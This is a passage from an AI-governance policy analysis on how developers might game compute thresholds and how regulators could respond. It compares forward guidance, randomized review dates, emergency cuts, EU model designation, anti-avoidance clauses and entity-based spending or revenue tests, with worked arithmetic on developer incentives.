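Continuous assessment also requires staff. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when the Commission's enforcement powers began in August, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If the unit concentrated on the ten to twenty most advanced models, as Erben and colleagues suggest, it would have two to four people for each. If it had to cover every model above 10^25 FLOP, each person would have about 56 models at the top of their projected range for August 2026, which is 2,007 models.

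### Whether forward guidance brings the timing problem back

Erben and colleagues suggest publishing projected ranges for future thresholds so that changes don't surprise developers. The ranges would not bind the regulator, which could still respond to an unexpected breakthrough. The ranges would follow the growth of the largest training runs, so a threshold reviewed every six months would roughly double each time.

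Guidance about a rising threshold does little harm. A developer planning a run of 1.5×10^26 FLOP might delay it for two months if it expected the threshold to rise from 10^26 to 2×10^26. The government would lose a report, but nobody would train a powerful model sooner than planned. Guidance about a falling threshold, however, encourages developers to train their models sooner.

Suppose that in July an agency projects a January threshold between 2.5×10^25 and 5×10^25 FLOP, down from 10^26. A developer planning a run of 6×10^25 knows that it will lose its exemption, so for this developer the range is as useful as an exact figure. A developer planning a run of 4×10^25 has to estimate its chances. If every proportional change within the range is equally likely, the chance that the threshold falls below its run is

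ln(4 ÷ 2.5) ÷ ln(5 ÷ 2.5) ≈ 68%.

If reporting duties would cost a developer $3 million, it should spend up to about $2 million on finishing a training run early. If the threshold would ban a run worth $100 million, it should spend up to $68 million.

A vaguer projection hardly helps. With a range from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, the chance of losing the exemption is still 78% for the run of 6×10^25 and 60% for the run of 4×10^25. A developer planning a run of 2×10^25, who would have been reassured by the narrower range, faces a 30% chance. It could also become hard to set a threshold below the range, because companies that had planned around it would object.

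Guidance therefore brings back the timing problem when thresholds fall. That is probably acceptable for reporting duties, because few developers would go to much trouble to avoid them. Under a ban, protecting runs already under way would give honest developers most of the security that guidance offers, without revealing to others how long they have before the threshold falls.

### Random review dates

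An agency could also keep the date of each cut unpredictable. Nobody seems to have proposed this for compute thresholds, so the case for it rests on arithmetic. Suppose the agency draws lots every month, with a one-in-twelve chance of a cut. A developer whose run takes four months has a

1 − (11/12)^4 ≈ 29%

chance of a cut before it finishes. Doubling its cluster and finishing in two months lowers the chance to 16%. If a ban would block a run worth $100 million, hurrying is now worth about $13 million, compared with the full $100 million when the developer knows that a cut will fall in the middle of its run. Since lost efficiency on the larger cluster could cost about $12 million, the developer would gain almost nothing. To avoid reporting duties costing $3 million, it would be worth spending only $400,000.

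This unpredictability has drawbacks. A developer that isn't trying to game the rules has the same 29% chance of losing its exemption during a run, unless the agency protects runs already under way. There is also a 35% chance that a whole year passes without a cut. The law could prevent this by guaranteeing one cut every calendar year, but if none had happened by the end of October, everyone would know that it was coming in November or December. Limiting the lottery to a window, say October to March, would lead developers to finish their runs in September.

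Open government also makes it hard to keep the timing of a change secret. An agency that consults industry before a review reveals that the review is coming. In the EU, Parliament and the member states have three months to object to a delegated act before it takes effect, which is long enough to complete a run of 6×10^25 FLOP on a doubled cluster. Random dates would suit an agency that could apply a published formula without consultation or outside approval.

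### Limits on the size and frequency of cuts

A limit on each cut reduces what companies can gain by lobbying and gives developers binding guidance about the next threshold. If the threshold cannot fall more than fourfold from 10^26 FLOP, a developer planning a run of 2.4×10^25 FLOP knows that the next cut will not affect it. A developer planning a run of 7×10^25 FLOP can be sure that the next cut will affect it only if the law also sets a minimum cut, such as 1.5-fold.

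Erben and colleagues mention a mandatory minimum period between changes as another source of stability. With a gap of six months, a developer that starts a four-month run within two months of a cut can be sure of finishing before the next one. Honest developers can train safely during the gap, and others gain little from it because they have to obey the new threshold. The drawback is that the agency can't respond quickly to new developments. If, a week after a cut, somebody published a method that made training ten times more efficient, the agency would have to wait almost six months to respond.

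### A fixed schedule with corrections

A legislature could publish a fixed schedule of threshold cuts and let an agency correct it when measurements show that it has drifted too far. Developers would know the scheduled cuts years ahead, and the agency would spread any correction over the following twelve months.

Suppose the schedule assumes that methods improve 2.83-fold a year, but they actually improve tenfold. After one year, the threshold is 3.5×10^25 FLOP when it should be 10^25, so it is 3.5 times too high. The agency adds a correction of that size to the second year's scheduled cuts, so each monthly cut is about 17% instead of 8%. At the end of the second year, the threshold is again 3.5 times too high because methods have kept improving faster than scheduled, but without the correction it would have been 12.5 times too high.

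The law would need to set a margin within which the agency leaves the schedule alone, or every review would reopen the argument over it. If the agency corrected only errors larger than a factor of two in a year, it would act when measured progress was below about 1.4-fold or above 5.7-fold. Six of the eight published estimates compared earlier fall outside that range, two below it and four above. Companies would therefore still lobby over which estimate to use, especially when a figure was near either limit.

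For reporting duties, this combination seems better than a pure schedule because it limits the damage from a bad forecast and still gives developers notice. But a year with a threshold 3.5 times too high may be too long for a ban.

### Emergency cuts

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a faster remedy. In an emergency, the director-general of its technical body can immediately change compute thresholds, the permitted size of unmonitored chip clusters, and the boundaries of restricted research. These changes expire after thirty days unless an executive council approves them. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and each member has a veto.

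Letting threshold cuts take effect immediately matters most for small runs. Inspectors already have to approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. If monitoring reveals worrying capabilities, the technical body can pause one of these runs, or a whole class of them, without changing a threshold. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval. Scher and colleagues estimate that a run of that size takes about a week on 16 H100 chips, so a developer given a month's notice of a cut could finish four. An emergency cut could bring such runs under monitoring the same day.

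The thirty-day limit prevents an official from rewriting the treaty alone, but a government that wants the old threshold back after an emergency cut only has to wait a month and use its veto. The council appoints the director-general for four years and can recall them, so a director-general who expects a veto may be reluctant to act at all. Letting a cut stand unless both governments voted to end it would be safer against a sudden danger, but governments might refuse to sign a treaty that let one official and a single rival state keep a limit in place.

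A national reporting law could adopt the thirty-day rule with less risk, since mistakenly lowering the threshold would only create some paperwork for developers. The law should define what counts as an emergency. Otherwise, a large company could present a new result as an alarming breakthrough to bring smaller rivals under the law.

### Designating models below the threshold

Rules can also make gaming less worthwhile by giving the threshold less importance, as the EU does by letting the Commission designate models below 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* (text as of 27 July 2026), it can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria are in an annex to the AI Act, and the Commission can update them by delegated act. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the criteria include a model's size, training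 data, cost, energy use, test results and reach, with 10,000 registered business users as one sign of wide reach.

If a developer thinks the Commission has a 30% chance of designating its model anyway, avoiding the threshold is worth 30% less, whichever tactic the developer uses. Designation also doesn't cover every other model of the same size, as a lower threshold would.

Discretion does make the rules less certain for honest developers. A provider that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment only after six months, and must bring new, detailed reasons. If the Commission refuses, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again. These are long waits in a field where the computation needed for a given capability may halve in eight months.

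The Commission also has to find these models. It has recruited 60 independent experts to the scientific panel, which can alert its AI Office to a model it suspects of posing a concrete risk. The panel held its second regular meeting, its first in person, on 23 November 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU's rules faced their first enforcement test in October, over incidents at AI laboratories. That case involved Anthropic and OpenAI, whose leading models hardly depend on being below the threshold, so it gives little idea of how the Commission would treat a small model that does depend on it.

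### Anti-avoidance clauses

Many tax codes let the authorities disregard an arrangement whose main purpose is to avoid tax. An AI law could include a similar clause letting a regulator treat two training runs as one if the developer had no good reason to separate them and did so to stay below the threshold. Such a clause would cover tricks that nobody had thought of when the law passed. Erben and colleagues expect many of these, because under any definition of training compute, developers can benefit from designs that satisfy its wording but defeat its purpose.

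The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already uses this approach for chips. Governments may not break up, conceal or reassign clusters to escape the rule that more than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a monitored facility. Owners of smaller sets of chips may not rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring. For training, the treaty removes the need to prove intent by presuming that any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence.

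Purpose is harder to prove under a reporting law. A regulator could show that a split run had no technical justification, but it would struggle to show that a developer finished training in December to avoid a January cut to the threshold, because the developer could say it wanted to release its model before a competitor. Such a clause also could not reasonably forbid a developer from choosing a smaller run, which the threshold encourages. Broad rules for counting compute are a better first defence against splitting. Casper and colleagues warn that leaving out repeated computations and abandoned branches, or counting only end-to-end training, would let developers omit substantial parts of their work.

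A clause based on capability avoids the question of purpose. Transformer's 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* describes versions of SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, which would also have covered models with similar capabilities to models above the threshold. The article calls the clause "a bit of a fudge" but defends it. The clause would cover a distilled model or one trained by a secret method, however little compute the developer had used.

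But a developer could not know whether its model was covered until someone tested the trained model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that a law may fail if each company decides alone whether it applies, as an earlier New York law on AI showed. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, proposes that Congress have a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, write a capability-based definition and keep it up to date in consultation with industry. Companies would then no longer decide for themselves whether the law applies, but they could lobby over the new definition.

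### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would base regulation mainly on the company rather than on any one model. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's case begins with the problems of counting training compute. A legislature has to decide whether to include failed runs that a developer restarts, synthetic data, and a model's learning after release. It may soon face a harder question, if a developer uses a covered model to discover a much more efficient design and then trains a successor below the threshold. The law would have to say whether the successor is covered because of how the developer found its design. Ball and Ramakrishnan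 expect American states to answer such questions differently, developers to aim just below the threshold, and regulators to spend their time auditing training records without making anybody safer.

Some supporters of company-wide rules compare AI companies to banks. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Similarly, some dangers from AI lie outside any single model. A developer may fail to protect a valuable algorithm from theft or to screen out employees who could sabotage its safety systems. Company-wide rules can address these failures. They can also require disclosures at regular intervals, so nobody has to decide when an updated model counts as a new one.

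This approach removes most of the incentive for the tactics described earlier. A company that spends $5 billion a year is covered whether it finishes a run in December or February, and whether it trains one large model or three smaller ones. It also has no reason to hide an efficiency gain from the regulator in order to keep a compute threshold high. Since companies' spending changes more slowly than their models, Ball and Ramakrishnan expect legislators to update the test less often.

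Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the most important objection to their own test, which is that it could miss companies behind the leaders. If dangerous capabilities spread widely, small developers could produce models that help people build biological weapons. They concede that they have no very good answer for these companies, though they think society should invest heavily in defences. Some people want compute thresholds to fall because of this situation. A spending test can therefore replace a falling threshold if the aim is to watch the leading companies, but not if it is to prevent anyone from training a model with a given capability.

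*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published a month earlier, calls generic tests based on the developer "generally undesirable" at present. It notes that they could miss a small company with a very influential model, like DeepSeek, and that measures such as staff numbers could bring in large companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test largely avoids the second problem because it counts only spending on advanced AI, but it does not solve the first. At the rental prices assumed earlier, $1 billion would pay for about seven runs of 10^26 FLOP, so an efficient company could train a series of powerful models and remain exempt.

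### Gaming revenue and spending tests

California and New York already use a test based on the developer, the $500 million revenue limit, but only alongside the compute threshold. The test counts the gross revenue of a company and its affiliates in the previous calendar year. In New York it replaced an earlier test based on compute, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Because a company has to meet both conditions, it can avoid the heavier duties by staying below either threshold.

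Using the previous year's revenue delays the heavier duties even when a developer does nothing to avoid them. A developer with revenue of $400 million in 2027 and $3 billion in 2028 would be free of those duties until January 2029, even if it released several of the world's most capable models during 2028. A company close to the limit could also postpone some sales from December to January.

Counting affiliates' revenue prevents a company from lowering its total by dividing revenue among subsidiaries, but it may not cover an independent distributor. If customers pay $600 million for access to a model and a distributor keeps 20%, the developer might record only $480 million, depending on how accounting rules treat the arrangement. A laboratory funded by investors doesn't need either method to keep its revenue low, because it can spend billions before it sells anything.

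Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would cover such a laboratory, but a company could still manipulate its spending. It might classify research as customer support, or buy $1.2 billion of chips and argue that only one year's depreciation counts, which would be $240 million if spread evenly over five years. It could also divide its research among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American courts and regulators have long treated related companies as one when their separation is artificial, in areas such as bankruptcy, labour law and banking. They add that so few companies could plausibly reach the limit that evasion would be easy to see. This last argument is convincing for companies already known as leading developers, but less so for a new one that regulators are not yet watching.

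The table applies the tests to three invented companies. The technology company has revenue of $60 billion, spends $3 billion a year on AI research and has trained nothing above 9×10^25 FLOP. The new laboratory has no revenue, spends $2 billion and has trained a model with 2×10^26 FLOP. The efficient laboratory has revenue of $100 million, spends $300 million and has trained a model with 9×10^24 FLOP, using methods twelve times as efficient as those available when the legislature chose the 10^26 threshold.

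| Test | Technology company | New laboratory | Efficient laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model above 10^26 | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |
| Model above 10^26 and revenue above $500 million | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| AI research spending above $1 billion | Covered | Covered | Exempt |
| EU threshold of 10^25, with designation | Covered | Covered | Covered only if the Commission designates its model |

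Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider tests that a company would meet through either its spending or its compute. A developer would then have to stay below both limits to be exempt, which is much harder than staying below one. The efficient laboratory would still be exempt, although its model is equivalent to one trained with about 1.1×10^26 FLOP using the original methods. Covering it would require a compute threshold that had been lowered to match the best methods, a capability-based clause, or a regulator with the power and staff to single it out.
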